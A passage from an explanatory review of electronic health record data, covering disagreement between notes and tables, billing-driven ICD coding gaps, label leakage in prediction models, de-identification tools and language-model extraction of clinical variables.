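The early-warning score built on nurses' recording habits uses such patterns deliberately, which isn't necessarily a mistake. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes this from a leak, because an unplanned test is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. But the model may mostly identify patients the staff are already worried about. The patterns can also change suddenly. In an example from *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a hospital starts to judge nurses by whether they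 tick a box for routine checks. Everyone then ticks it, so the box no longer distinguishes one patient from another.

It may be impossible to separate the patient's condition from the hospital's routine using the data alone. A common approach is to look for patterns that hold at every hospital, on the assumption that biology is the same everywhere and routines differ. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that this approach can't settle the question, whether or not a pattern holds everywhere, because a different explanation can fit the same data equally well. Tests that every patient receives can help, since who gets them doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion, but only under further conditions, such as every hospital using the same laboratory method.

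### When notes and tables disagree

Notes and tables describe the same hospital stay, so researchers can check one against the other. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 105 notes from MIMIC-III with 14 of its tables. Annotators marked every item in a note that should also appear in the tables, leaving out earlier illnesses and future plans, and then searched for it there. For "anaemia on admission", they checked the haemoglobin values from the day before admission to the day after. For a statement that a patient had no fever from day three to day five, they needed all the temperatures from those days. Two people labelled each note separately and agreed on 89% of the labels before settling their differences.

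| Notes | Number | Items | Items the tables did not support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 38 | 3,497 | 1,456 | 42% |
| Physicians' notes | 33 | 2,841 | 453 | 16% |
| Nursing notes | 34 | 1,704 | 286 | 17% |
| All | 105 | 8,042 | 2,195 | 27% |

For 51% of the unsupported items, the tables had a matching entry that differed in some detail, and for the other 49% they had none. The most common difference was in the time (50.3%), followed by the value (30.5%), and most items differed in only one respect. Mismatched times were especially common in discharge summaries, which are written in retrospect and cover a whole stay. In nursing notes, missing entries were more common than differing ones, probably because many bedside observations have no field of their own. A mismatch doesn't show which source is wrong, so a hospital can't simply assume the tables are correct.

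Kwon and colleagues also built software in which a language model extracts the items from a note and searches the tables for each one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, it labelled between 73% and 80% of the items correctly, depending on the type of note, when the scoring allowed for clinically equivalent answers. An older system with the same model labelled 28% to 49% correctly. Since 73% of all items agreed with the tables, a program that found every item and always answered "consistent" would do about as well as the new software. The main results don't show separately how many of the contradictions the software found. Its most common error was to stop searching too early, so it could report an entry as missing when it was in a table the software hadn't opened.

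## How coded diagnoses and procedures differ from the written record

A hospital stay is recorded in codes as well as in notes and tables. Someone chooses the codes from a fixed list, usually after the patient has left and mainly for billing. The codes leave out much of what clinicians write and include facts that nobody knew during the stay.

### From the chart to the bill

In an American hospital, a certified coder reads the record at the end of the stay and assigns a main diagnosis, secondary diagnoses and procedures. A program then uses these codes to place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of stays that need similar resources, and the payment depends on the group. Gabel, Gal and colleagues (2024) explain in *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* that many groups have three versions: one for patients with no complicating illness,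 one for those with a complicating illness, and one for those with a major complicating illness. A secondary code for acute pancreatitis can therefore raise the payment for a patient admitted with fluid around the lungs, while many other secondary codes do not change it.

Doctors choose some codes during the stay, because the software often prompts them for a diagnosis when they order a test or a drug. They usually search for the illness by name in SNOMED CT, and the software stores the matching ICD code, which the coder can later carry over to the bill.

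Billing rules allow a coder to include an illness only if the patient has it and a clinician has documented it and done something about it. If a patient's blood sodium is slightly low and nobody mentions or treats it, the diagnosis should not be on the bill, even though the value is in the laboratory table. Some insurers also limit the number of codes. At the hospitals of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), 6,493 admissions under Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, reached its limit of 25 codes in 2019, nearly half of all Medicare admissions there. Staff then have to decide which illnesses to leave out, and payment influences the choice.

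*Underestimated prevalence of heart failure in hospital inpatients* (Kaspar, Fette and colleagues, 2018) describes similar incentives in Germany, where hospitals favour the diagnoses that bring the best payment. Health insurers and official registries receive only the most important codes for each stay, so a secondary illness can disappear from the statistics even if the hospital coded it.

### One patient in notes and codes

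Suppose the 78-year-old woman with the admission form has a heart ultrasound on her third day in hospital that confirms heart failure. The table shows how a coder would probably handle her notes.

| In the notes | Probable code | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "HF?" on arrival, weak left ventricle on the ultrasound scan | I50, heart failure | The doubt on arrival, the day of the scan and the measurements |
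| "known AF" | I48, atrial fibrillation | How long she has had it and how it affects her |
| "no DM" | None | That a doctor ruled out diabetes |
| "stopped ramipril 2/52 ago, cough" | Probably none | A possible reason for her breathlessness |

A doctor writes "HF?" (possible heart failure) to tell colleagues what to check next. The code for heart failure, I50, is used for billing and national statistics, where it doesn't matter when the doctors became sure. If the patient also caught pneumonia on her fifth day in hospital, its code would appear in the same list as the code for the atrial fibrillation she had before she arrived.

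Codes also cannot mark a diagnosis as uncertain, as a question mark does in written notes. If the patient had gone home before the scan, the coder would have had to enter heart failure, enter only the symptom of breathlessness, or leave both out. Anyone reading the codes later could not tell that the doctors had been uncertain.

The code is less ambiguous than the note because the coder has already worked out that "AF" means atrial fibrillation, and I48 means the same in every ward and language.

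Procedure codes come from separate lists, such as CPT in the United States and OPS in Germany. Procedures are easier to place in time than diagnoses, since they happen at a definite moment. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Cosmos, a pooled database of patient records run by the American software company Epic, procedures have a start time but diagnoses have only a date. However, a procedure code records only that a procedure, such as a scan, was done. The result is in the report, which is often free text.

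### How much the codes and the text overlap

Seinen and colleagues measured the overlap between notes and structured data for 1.8 million patients of Dutch family doctors, who enter codes themselves. Their software found 635 million medical concepts in the notes, and the researchers kept the 502 million that had no qualifier such as "no", "previously" or "mother". As in the comparison of American flowsheets, a language model then turned the name of every concept, from both the notes and the structured data, into numbers, and software scored the similarity of each pair on a scale from −1 to 1.

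For each structured concept, the researchers looked for the most similar concept in the same patient's text, and for each concept in the text, the most similar structured one. To set the minimum similarity for a match, they judged 1,764 pairs by hand and looked for the score that best separated real matches from false ones. This score ranged from 0.55 to 0.65 across samples, and they chose 0.65, the strictest.

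| Share with a match on the other side | Whole record | Single visit |
|---|---|---|
| Structured concepts of all kinds | 42% | 25% |
| Concepts in the text of all kinds | 13% | 7% |
| Coded diagnoses | 75% | 55% |
| Diagnoses in the text | 36% | 22% |

About 75% of the coded diagnoses appeared in the text, but only 42% of all structured concepts did, partly because structured concepts also include prescriptions and measurements, and doctors have little reason to repeat a laboratory value in a note. In the other direction, 13% of text concepts had a structured match. The number of matched concepts was similar, at about 55 million structured and 67 million in the text, so the percentages differ mostly because the text contained almost four times as many concepts in total.

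If the extraction software misses a diagnosis in a note, the code for that diagnosis appears to have no match, so the true share of structured concepts that appear in the text may be higher than 42%. If the software finds a concept that isn't there, that concept usually has no matching code, which lowers the 13% figure. Both figures would be higher at a threshold of 0.55, which was the best value for one of the four samples. The comparison for whole records also ignores dates, so a code from 2021 can match a sentence from 2023.

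A German registry shows how the design of a form affects such figures. *Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,069 stroke patients at 30 hospitals who had a blood clot removed from a brain artery through a catheter. At four points between the treatment and a 90-day check, staff recorded complications in fixed fields and could add others as free text. The fixed fields are registry entries, not ICD codes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sorted 9,146 text entries into 89 categories, and the researchers counted each complication once per patient and time point. The table leaves out deaths.

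| Where staff recorded the complication | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in free text, no matching field on the form | 7,546 | 46.1% |
| Only in free text, although the form had a field | 1,345 | 8.2% |
| Only in a structured field | 6,736 | 41.2% |
| In both | 732 | 4.5% |

Of the complications, 54.3% appeared only in free text. Most of these were illnesses such as pneumonia, urinary infection and delirium, for which the form had no field. The overlap between fields and free text was only 4.5%, partly because the text boxes were meant for whatever the fields didn't cover. The 1,345 complications that staff described in free text while leaving the matching field empty are better evidence of incomplete structured data. They added 19.6% to the number entered in the fields for the same complications.

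GPT-5.4 agreed closely with two clinicians on 300 entries (F1 of 96.5%), but the clinicians saw its answers before resolving their own disagreements, which may have raised the score. Some categories are also broader than their names. "Myocardial infarction", for example, includes entries that mention only a raised blood marker of heart damage, so the counts can't be taken as numbers of confirmed diagnoses.

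The researchers then tested whether the extra information improved predictions of patients' condition after 90 days. Adding the number and types of complications from both sources raised the AUROC for death to 0.833, from 0.815 with a simple count from the structured fields. Some of that gain came from distinguishing between types of complication, which the simple count ignored. The gain disappeared once the model also included the stroke severity score at discharge. Much of what doctors had written about complications therefore seems to have been reflected in the patient's condition by discharge, at least for predicting death.

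### Illnesses without a code

Kaspar and colleagues tested how well ICD codes identify patients with heart failure at the university hospital in Würzburg. A cardiologist reviewed the discharge letter, the codes and any ultrasound report for all 1,042 cases treated in one medical department in January 2009, and judged that 222 of the patients had heart failure. The researchers compared this judgement with the codes and several automatic searches.

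| Search | Patients found | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD codes only | 117 | 110 | 94% | 50% |
| Codes, letters and ultrasound, chosen by experts | 253 | 193 | 76% | 87% |
| Best combination found by a program | 209 | 186 | 89% | 84% |

Patients with a heart-failure code almost always had heart failure, but half of the patients with heart failure had no code. The best combination of criteria accepted patients who had the code, whose letter mentioned heart failure, decompensation or a failing pump, or whose ultrasound scan showed that with each beat the heart pumped out 45% or less of the blood that had filled it. Of the 209 patients it found, 56% had the code and 59% had a term for heart failure in the letter, so searching the letters for those terms alone would also have missed many patients.

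The researchers used the same 1,042 cases to choose the best combination and to measure its performance, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new cases. The reference standard also depends on a single cardiologist, who could see the codes while judging the cases. If seeing the codes influenced those judgments, it probably made the codes look better than they were.

The combination found 18,167 people with heart failure among all inpatients from 2000 to 2015. The researchers report that codes missed 31% of cases over the whole period and up to 55% in a single year. Their breakdown by person gives 26%, perhaps because it counts patients differently. The gap narrowed in later years, after the hospital had opened a centre for heart failure. Over the same period, the share of the department's inpatients with heart failure rose from about 15% to about 35%. Kaspar and colleagues think the centre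 may have attracted more such patients and also made staff more likely to code the disease. A model trained only on the codes could not separate these two effects.

Payment may explain many of the missing codes. Of the patients whose heart failure appeared only in other sources, 60% had a code for high blood pressure, so coders had recorded at least one of their other illnesses. Heart failure was probably not the reason for the stay, and coding it would probably have added little to the bill.

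Financial interest doesn't guarantee complete coding. Gabel and colleagues wrote rules to identify 19 conditions from laboratory values, drugs and nursing entries, and ran them on about 35,000 UCLA admissions from 2019. In 32.9% of admissions, the patient met the criteria for at least one condition that had no matching code. The researchers estimated, using assumed prices, that the hospitals could have charged about $22.7 million more.

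| Condition | Admissions that met the rule | Without a matching code |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium (positive test in intensive care) | 710 | 80% |
| Low sodium (134 mmol/L or less) | 9,772 | 62% |
| Chronic heart failure | 1,363 | 21% |
| HIV | 299 | 7% |
| Organ transplant | 2,801 | 4% |

Lifelong conditions that affect every treatment decision nearly always had a code, while passing abnormalities often had none. Many of these omissions were probably correct. A single sodium value of 134 met the rule for low sodium, but the hospital was not entitled to bill for it unless a doctor wrote about it and treated it. The rules also missed many patients. For heart failure, 4,374 admissions had a code without meeting the rule, more than three times as many as met it. Gabel and colleagues therefore see the software as a way to flag cases for a person to check.

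### When codes and notes share a mistake

Comparing codes with notes shows where they differ, but both can be wrong. Chuang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?*, checked both against expert diagnoses. They studied 4,542 visits in 2021 to two American university dental clinics that used the same software and list of diagnoses. At each visit, the dentist should have recorded a gum diagnosis, ranging from healthy or inflamed gums to stage IV periodontitis, the most severe stage of a disease that destroys the bone around the teeth. A language model extracted the diagnoses from the notes. Two gum specialists reviewed a sample of the patients' charts and agreed on a correct diagnosis for each.

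| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a coded diagnosis | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Visits with a diagnosis in the notes | 84.5% | 34.7% |
| Visits with neither | 4.4% | 35.8% |
| Coded diagnoses that matched the experts | 44.5% | 48.9% |
| Diagnoses in the notes that matched the experts | 50.9% | 51.6% |

The notes were slightly more complete at the first clinic and much less complete at the second. Both formats matched the experts only about half the time. The notes matched them slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers gave more weight to large errors, the notes did clearly better at the second clinic, so their mistakes there tended to be smaller.

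When a visit had both a code and a written diagnosis, the two agreed 85% of the time. Since each was wrong about half the time, they must often have contained the same wrong stage. In those cases, the dentist probably made the mistake before recording the diagnosis, while assessing the gums and applying a classification that was only a few years old. Better software for reading notes or a stricter form would not correct such mistakes.

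In the 287 visits where the code and the notes disagreed, they usually differed by two stages or more, and the code was milder in 68%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that dentists may pick the closest option on the list when none fits exactly. They didn't check whether the code or the notes were right, so the notes may sometimes have exaggerated the disease. Still, a clinic would get a milder picture of its patients' gum disease from its codes than from its notes.

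### Codes that reveal the outcome

The late timing of codes causes label leakage, in which a model is trained on information that reveals the outcome and would not exist when the prediction is made. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis, the patient develops septic shock, and days later the patient's heart stops. On the first day, a doctor knows only about the pain, but a model given the final list of codes also receives the shock and the cardiac arrest, which make the death easy to predict.

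Researchers at the University of Chicago tested how well models could predict death in hospital from ICD codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, and 2% of the admissions ended in death. They trained three standard models on only the ICD codes from the same stay, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. On later admissions, the models reached an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that used many other kinds of data from the same hospital.

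The most influential codes explain the result. In one model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. Another model also relied on a code for a scratched cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is fairly stable, which would make the code a sign of a better prognosis.

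Ramadan and colleagues checked how often models use codes assigned after discharge to predict events during the same stay. They read the 100 studies with the most citations per year among those that had built predictive models on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, 50 for each database. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that stay's ICD codes as input, although the documentation of both databases states that the codes date from after discharge. These were much-cited studies of data from one American hospital, so the rate among all published models could be higher or lower. Ramadan and colleagues also didn't measure how much the codes had improved each study's results. A code for long-standing diabetes inflates results far less than one for brain death, since doctors usually know about the diabetes on the first day.

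American hospitals mark whether each coded illness was present on admission, but the mark does not reliably show which codes a model could use at that point. Coders add it after they have assigned the code, and it indicates when the illness began, which can be days before anyone recognised it. A pneumonia that doctors identified on the third day may correctly have the mark, yet a model making predictions on the first day should not be given that diagnosis. Ramadan and colleagues would instead accept codes from earlier stays, provided that nobody has changed them since in a dispute with an insurer, or a list of the patient's problems with the time of each entry. MIMIC has neither the list nor the times at which staff entered the codes.

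Codes also cause problems when they serve as the outcome a model predicts. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built models at two German hospitals to warn of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury. They identified kidney injury by medical criteria but relied on discharge ICD codes for delirium and sepsis. These codes don't show when the illness began, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an alert came before or after onset. They counted an alert at any time during the stay as correct, even though staff might already have been treating the patient.

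They also checked the models' inputs by hand and removed those with a suspiciously strong link to the outcome, such as entries that staff usually make only once they suspect the illness. This reduces leakage but doesn't help with missing codes. Only 1.15% of cases at one of the hospitals, a heart centre, had delirium by this definition. Delirium is common after heart surgery, so the true figure was probably higher. If coding there was as incomplete as in UCLA's intensive care units, the model learned from many patients whose records wrongly showed no delirium.

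### What codes are good for

The main advantage of codes is that hospitals already assign them for billing, so a researcher can find everyone with a heart-failure code in a few minutes. To search the letters, however, Kaspar and colleagues had to write patterns for German synonyms, word parts, typing errors and negations, and a hospital that writes its letters differently or in another language would need new patterns.

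A researcher who needs patients who definitely have heart failure can accept a search that finds only half of them if 94% of those it finds have the disease. The experts' wider search found 83 more true cases in Würzburg, but also 53 more people who didn't have heart failure. Codes alone are a poor choice for counting how many people have heart failure or for training a model to recognise who doesn't.

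A fixed list of codes also makes it possible to compare countries. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model, Delphi-2M, on the disease histories of 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They then tested it unchanged on 1.9 million people in Denmark. The model uses a person's past illnesses to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, about as accurately as existing single-disease models. A similar test on free text would have had to account for differences in language and clinical habits.

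Coding practice can change even when the code list stays the same, as it did in Würzburg over 16 years. The list itself also changes. American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD on 1 October 2015, in the middle of the period that MIMIC-IV covers. Ramadan and colleagues had to translate the newer codes back into the older ones, which lost some detail. The loss didn't matter for their question but could for others.

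### Models trained on coded events

The largest models trained on hospital and practice records rely on codes being uniform. The Cosmos database contains records, with names removed, of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems that use Epic's software. Waxler and colleagues, most of whom work for Epic, trained a family of models on 118 million of these patients. Epic first called the models Comet and now calls them Curiosity.

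The models work much like language models, with medical events in place of words. The software turns each patient's record into a chronological sequence of tokens. An ICD code becomes up to three tokens, from general to specific. A laboratory result becomes two, one for the test and one for the range its value falls in. Other tokens represent the time between events. The model learns to predict the next token, so it can extend a patient's record with possible future events. To estimate the risk of a readmission, the software generates many such futures and calculates the share that include one. If 12 out of 60 do, the estimated risk is 20%.

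Waxler and colleagues tried the largest model on 78 tasks, including predicting disease risk, later blood test results and length of hospital stay. On most of them it matched or beat models that the researchers had trained specifically for the task, although it had no such training itself. It did worse than the specialised models at predicting disease in patients being treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why.

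*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor about four times as large, trained on 172 million patients, including children. The new model predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the older model and 0.719 for a specialised one. Its error in predicting blood values such as cholesterol was 18% to 46% lower than the older model's. Its predictions of how long adults would stay in hospital were off by 2.77 days on average, hardly better than the older model's 2.85 days.

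Two of the changes concern information that the older model received too early. In that model, a laboratory result appeared at the time a nurse took the blood. In the new one, only a marker for the test appears then, and the value is added when the laboratory reports it. The new model also no longer receives the main diagnosis when predicting the length of a stay, because doctors may not know it on admission. Diagnoses still have only a date, and the software places them at midnight or at the start of the visit, so a prediction in the middle of a stay could use a diagnosis that a doctor made later the same day. To avoid this when predicting deaths in hospital, the researchers ended the patient's history at admission.

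The new model also receives blood pressure, weight and non-numeric laboratory results, but no clinical notes. Nagarathnam and colleagues point out that the records may omit deaths at home. They want the model tested on new patients during their treatment before hospitals use it routinely.

ICD codes also define most of the diseases that the models predict. In the tests of new long-term illness, a patient counted as having heart failure if the code appeared at two outpatient visits, or at one emergency visit or hospital stay. The models are therefore scored on whether they predict the code, and a patient whose heart failure is recorded only in a discharge letter, as it was for many in Würzburg, counts as not having it.

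## Preparing the record for use, step by step

Registries and most predictive models need a table with a fixed set of columns, and a hospital record needs several rounds of preparation to fit into one. The steps below follow a common order, although projects rearrange and skip some. The invented admission form of the 78-year-old woman is short enough to follow through every step. Her doctor typed into four of its five fields and left "smoker" blank.

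### Rebuilding the document from its rows

The database supplies four separate rows. Software gathers the rows that share a patient, a form and a time, puts them in the order of the original screen and prints each label in front of its value. The result is a short text:

*Admission form, 10 March, 14:10. Reason for admission: SOB. Previous illnesses: HF? known AF, no DM. Smoker: no entry. Weight (kg): approx. 70. Other (allergies, recent changes in medication): stopped ramipril 2/52 ago, cough.*

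The software has to take the unit, the hint in brackets and the blank field from the version of the hospital's form definition that staff used on 10 March. If the hospital has since renamed "Other" as "Allergies" and the software prints the new label, the rebuilt form will list ramipril as an allergy.

### Removing duplicates

Suppose a ward doctor copies the line about ramipril into the notes of 11 and 12 March. This step takes every document in the woman's record, and its output should contain the line once, dated 10 March, with a reference to the copies. A program can find copies by looking for long identical runs of words, as the Pennsylvania study of repeated text did. The program should keep the earliest version, because "2/52 ago" is wrong in the later ones.

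The typical error when removing duplicates is to delete separate measurements that have the same value. If a nurse weighs a patient on 10 and 17 March and gets 70 kg both times, the second entry is a new measurement.

Repetition also occurs within a single note. Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, describe 290 notes from an emergency department in Turin. Clinicians marked every fact in them that belonged on a research form. They marked the same item more than once with the same value in 28% of the notes, and with different values in 0.8%. The researchers don't regard these contradictions as mistakes, since a patient's condition can change during the stay. A program that allows only one value per item in each note therefore needs a rule for choosing between them.

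### De-identification

Before hospitals share notes with outside researchers, they usually have to remove details that could identify the patient. The American privacy law HIPAA lists such details in its Safe Harbor rule. The woman's age of 78 may stay, because only ages of 90 and over count as identifying. Hospitals must remove her patient number and the date "10 March", though they may keep the year.

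Deleting the dates would make it impossible to tell what happened first. One alternative is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same random interval. Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues (2025), in *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, did this separately for each passage in the German urology notes they published. As an unusual precaution, they used only letters about patients who had been dead for at least ten years.

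Researchers judge this step, and extraction later on, by the same precision, recall and F1 as the reading of tick boxes. The formulas are:

- Precision = correct finds ÷ everything the software marked
- Recall = correct finds ÷ everything it should have marked
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared several programs on notes from one Boston hospital in which invented names and dates had replaced the real ones. Burkin's software combines fixed patterns with Gemma 4 26B, a language model that runs on a single workstation, and can add a smaller model trained on labelled clinical notes. It removes any text that at least one of these components marks as identifying.

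| Software | Method | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philter | Rules and word lists | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| deid | Rules and word lists | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn | Trained model | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Burkin's, first version | Patterns and language model | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
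| Burkin's, second version | The same plus a trained model | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

On the nursing notes, the first version has an F1 of 0.89 and the second 0.70. A hospital that wants to publish its notes might still choose the second, because a missed name does more harm than a deleted word. Its low precision is also less serious than it sounds, because the nursing notes contain few identifiers and the second version removed only 0.57% of the other text.

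The comparison somewhat favours Burkin's software, because Burkin adjusted it on other notes from the same collections. The competing programs ran as supplied, although deid's developers had built it on these same nursing notes. In the discharge summaries, the second version missed nearly three identifiers per document. Almost all were names that Burkin had inserted where the hospital's earlier de-identification had left a gap without recording what it removed, so results on real summaries could be quite different.

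When the language model checked its own list and removed mistakes, recall fell from 95.7% to 71.1% and precision rose by only about three percentage points. The check worked much better when the language model reviewed the trained model's findings instead and left place names alone, raising precision by 12 points and losing only two identifiers. This result is a reason to test self-checking before using it for extraction as well.

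The opposite error is to remove medical content. A program that mistakes "AF" and "DM" for initials would delete the woman's irregular heartbeat and the statement that she doesn't have diabetes. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, measured how often this happens. They ran several programs on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and 204 Canadian letters referring patients to rheumatologists. They drew 500 wrongly removed words or parts of words from each program's output, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether the loss changed clinical information.

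When Meta's language model Llama 3.3 wrongly removed text, clinical information was lost in 18% of cases in the referral letters and 50% in the discharge summaries. For an older program, Deidentify, the share in the discharge summaries was 89%. Physicians rated most of these losses (68% to 87%, depending on the program and the notes) as having a high clinical impact. Llama wrongly removed about 25 words or parts of words per discharge summary, so about a dozen of them would have carried clinical information.

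Aghakasiri and colleagues also tested an automatic method for detecting such losses, which compares the ICD codes predicted from a note before and after de-identification. Its results hardly matched human judgement on the discharge summaries, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. Deleting a test result or a patient's job from a note can matter for treatment without changing any ICD code.

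Earlier studies are hard to compare because researchers report different measures on different data. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without giving it examples, researchers reported an F1 of 0.58 in one paper and 0.99 in another, on versions of the same collection of notes.

### Splitting the text into sections

This step divides the clean document into labelled parts, such as history, examination and plan. Later software uses the labels to interpret each sentence, since a heart attack under "family history" belongs to a relative. On the admission form, the field labels already serve as headings, and the typical error is to trust them too much. The doctor typed "HF?" under "Previous illnesses" but meant a current suspicion, and a program that relies on the heading will record it as a past illness.

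The review by Pomares-Quimbaya and colleagues covers 39 studies of section splitting published up to 2018. Most (59%) used hand-written rules, 22% used trained models and 19% combined the two. Rules gave the best results, although the combined methods were used on harder tasks. Nearly half of the studies assumed that every section has a heading.

Recent projects still use rules for this step. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion of 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into tables. De-identification had deleted words even in the headings, so "Discharge" followed by a gap could introduce either the patient's condition or the place the patient went next. The summaries nearly always keep their sections in the same order, so a program could work out most of the damaged headings, and people settled the remaining 5,461 by hand. The researchers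 left out about 9% of the original documents because they were not discharge summaries or because their sections were out of order or badly incomplete. If untidy summaries come more often from certain wards or from hurried discharges, the tables underrepresent those patients.

Lenz and colleagues cut much more text, keeping only blocks with the German word for "diagnosis" in the heading. These blocks included nearly all the summaries of patients' tumours. In one case, the remaining text did not show whether a tumour was malignant, and they had to go back to the original letter.

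### Correcting and expanding the text

Next, software corrects spelling and writes out abbreviations. The form's "SOB" becomes "shortness of breath", "known AF" becomes "known atrial fibrillation" and "2/52 ago" becomes "two weeks ago". "HF?" should become "suspected heart failure". The typical error is to write "heart failure", which turns a suspected diagnosis into a confirmed one.

*Preprocessing of Physician Notes by LLMs Improves Clinical Concept Extraction* (2025) tested this step on 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic in Chicago. On average, GPT-4o expanded 12.6 abbreviations per note, corrected 3.3 spelling errors and 4.9 grammar errors, and replaced 3.1 informal expressions with standard terms. It also sorted the content under fixed headings. Doc2Hpo, an older program, then searched the notes for terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of symptoms and signs.

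The program's F1 was 0.40 on the original notes and 0.61 on the corrected ones. Recall rose only from 0.61 to 0.68. These figures imply that precision rose from roughly 0.30 to 0.55, so most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. The correction took about ten seconds a note and cost $5 per 1,000 notes.

The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because GPT-4o also helped produce the answer key. It listed the relevant phrases in each original note, and Doc2Hpo turned them into the terms that counted as correct. If GPT-4o tends to use certain wordings, they will appear in both the corrected notes and the key. People reviewed the phrases, but the researchers suggest that experts label the notes from scratch in future.

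Reviewers who compared 100 corrected notes with the originals found no change of meaning. Yet one of the study's examples of a correction replaces "feeling blue", which a patient may say after a bad week, with "symptoms of depression", which suggests an illness. A careful project therefore stores the original wording next to the corrected version.

### Extracting variables into a fixed schema

A schema is a list of the variables to extract and the answers allowed for each. For the admission form, it might include heart failure, atrial fibrillation, diabetes, smoking, weight and each drug. The allowed answers determine how much of the original information is kept. If heart failure allows only "yes" and "no", software has to turn a doctor's "HF?" into one or the other. If the options are "confirmed", "suspected", "ruled out" and "not mentioned", it can record that the doctor was unsure. Smoking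 also needs an answer such as "not recorded".

The software that fills in the schema can work in three ways. Hand-written rules look for patterns, such as "stopped" followed by the name of a drug. They are cheap and easy to inspect, but a rule like this would miss "no longer takes ramipril". A trained model learns from notes that people have labelled, and it may do badly on notes from elsewhere. Burkin cites a model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from another collection, while programs with word lists found 97%. Large language models need only written instructions and perhaps a few examples, but they cost more to run and sometimes add things the note doesn't contain.

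Schwethelm and colleagues used the simplest method that worked for each section. Rules alone handled 99% of the allergy lists, 72% of the entries on the patient's condition at discharge and 20% of those on major procedures. Two inexpensive Gemini models handled the rest, including all the drug lists and physical examinations. The language models cost €1,895 in total, or about 0.6 cents per summary. After attempts to have a language model design the schemas failed, doctors helped design them over several rounds. Long instructions could make the results worse, because each extra rule made the models more likely to apply exceptions to simple cases.

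Three doctors then compared the results with the original text in 171 summaries for each of ten sections. They made 13,744 judgements on single items.

| Section | Items correct | Summaries with the whole section correct |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Drugs on admission | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| Drugs at discharge | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Physical examination | 95.2% | 80.7% |
| Past medical history | 95.2% | 72.8% |
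| Important test results | 92.2% | 89.5% |

The most common error was an omission (231 cases), followed by a wrong detail, such as a dose or category (157). The model changed the meaning in 42 cases and added information that wasn't in the note in 14. For instance, one note mentioned two stents without giving their location, and the model recorded stents in the heart's arteries. The percentages exclude 992 items that the doctors found ambiguous. Nearly all of these came from the drug lists, where one doctor regularly marked an entry as ambiguous if the note didn't give the drug's strength.

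Hospitals that are not allowed to send notes to an outside company can run a smaller model on their own computers. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* (Wiest, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM-AIx, a free program for this that doctors can use without programming. The user defines the variables to extract and prepares reference answers for a sample of documents. The program converts the documents to text, using character recognition for scans. A language model then fills in the variables, and the program compares the output with the reference answers.

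A version of Llama 3.1 extracted the tumour's stage and related details from 100 American pathology reports on bowel cancer with an average accuracy of 87%. A simple keyword search did well on how far the tumour had grown into the surrounding tissue, which pathologists state explicitly, but failed on spread to the lymph nodes or other organs, which they describe in more varied ways.

The model rarely recognised when a tumour had been removed without a clear margin, a serious weakness that the overall figure does not show. In 86% of reports it correctly recorded whether the margin was clear, with an F1 of 0.92. But the published rates imply that only about 14 reports lacked a clear margin, and that the model wrongly recorded a clear one in about 13 of them. One reason may be that some reports contradict themselves. One called the margin negative, meaning clear, although cancer lay less than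 a millimetre from it, which many doctors would regard as a positive margin.

Kaczmarek and colleagues show how misleading a high score can be when most answers are blank. Their research form has 134 items, and a typical note contains information on fewer than six. They compared a small Llama model from 2024, which processed each item separately and could answer "unknown" to any of them, with a program that answered "unknown" every time.

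| Method | F1, every answer counting equally (micro) | F1, every possible value counting equally (macro) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 0.963 | 0.353 |
| Llama model | 0.920 | 0.548 |

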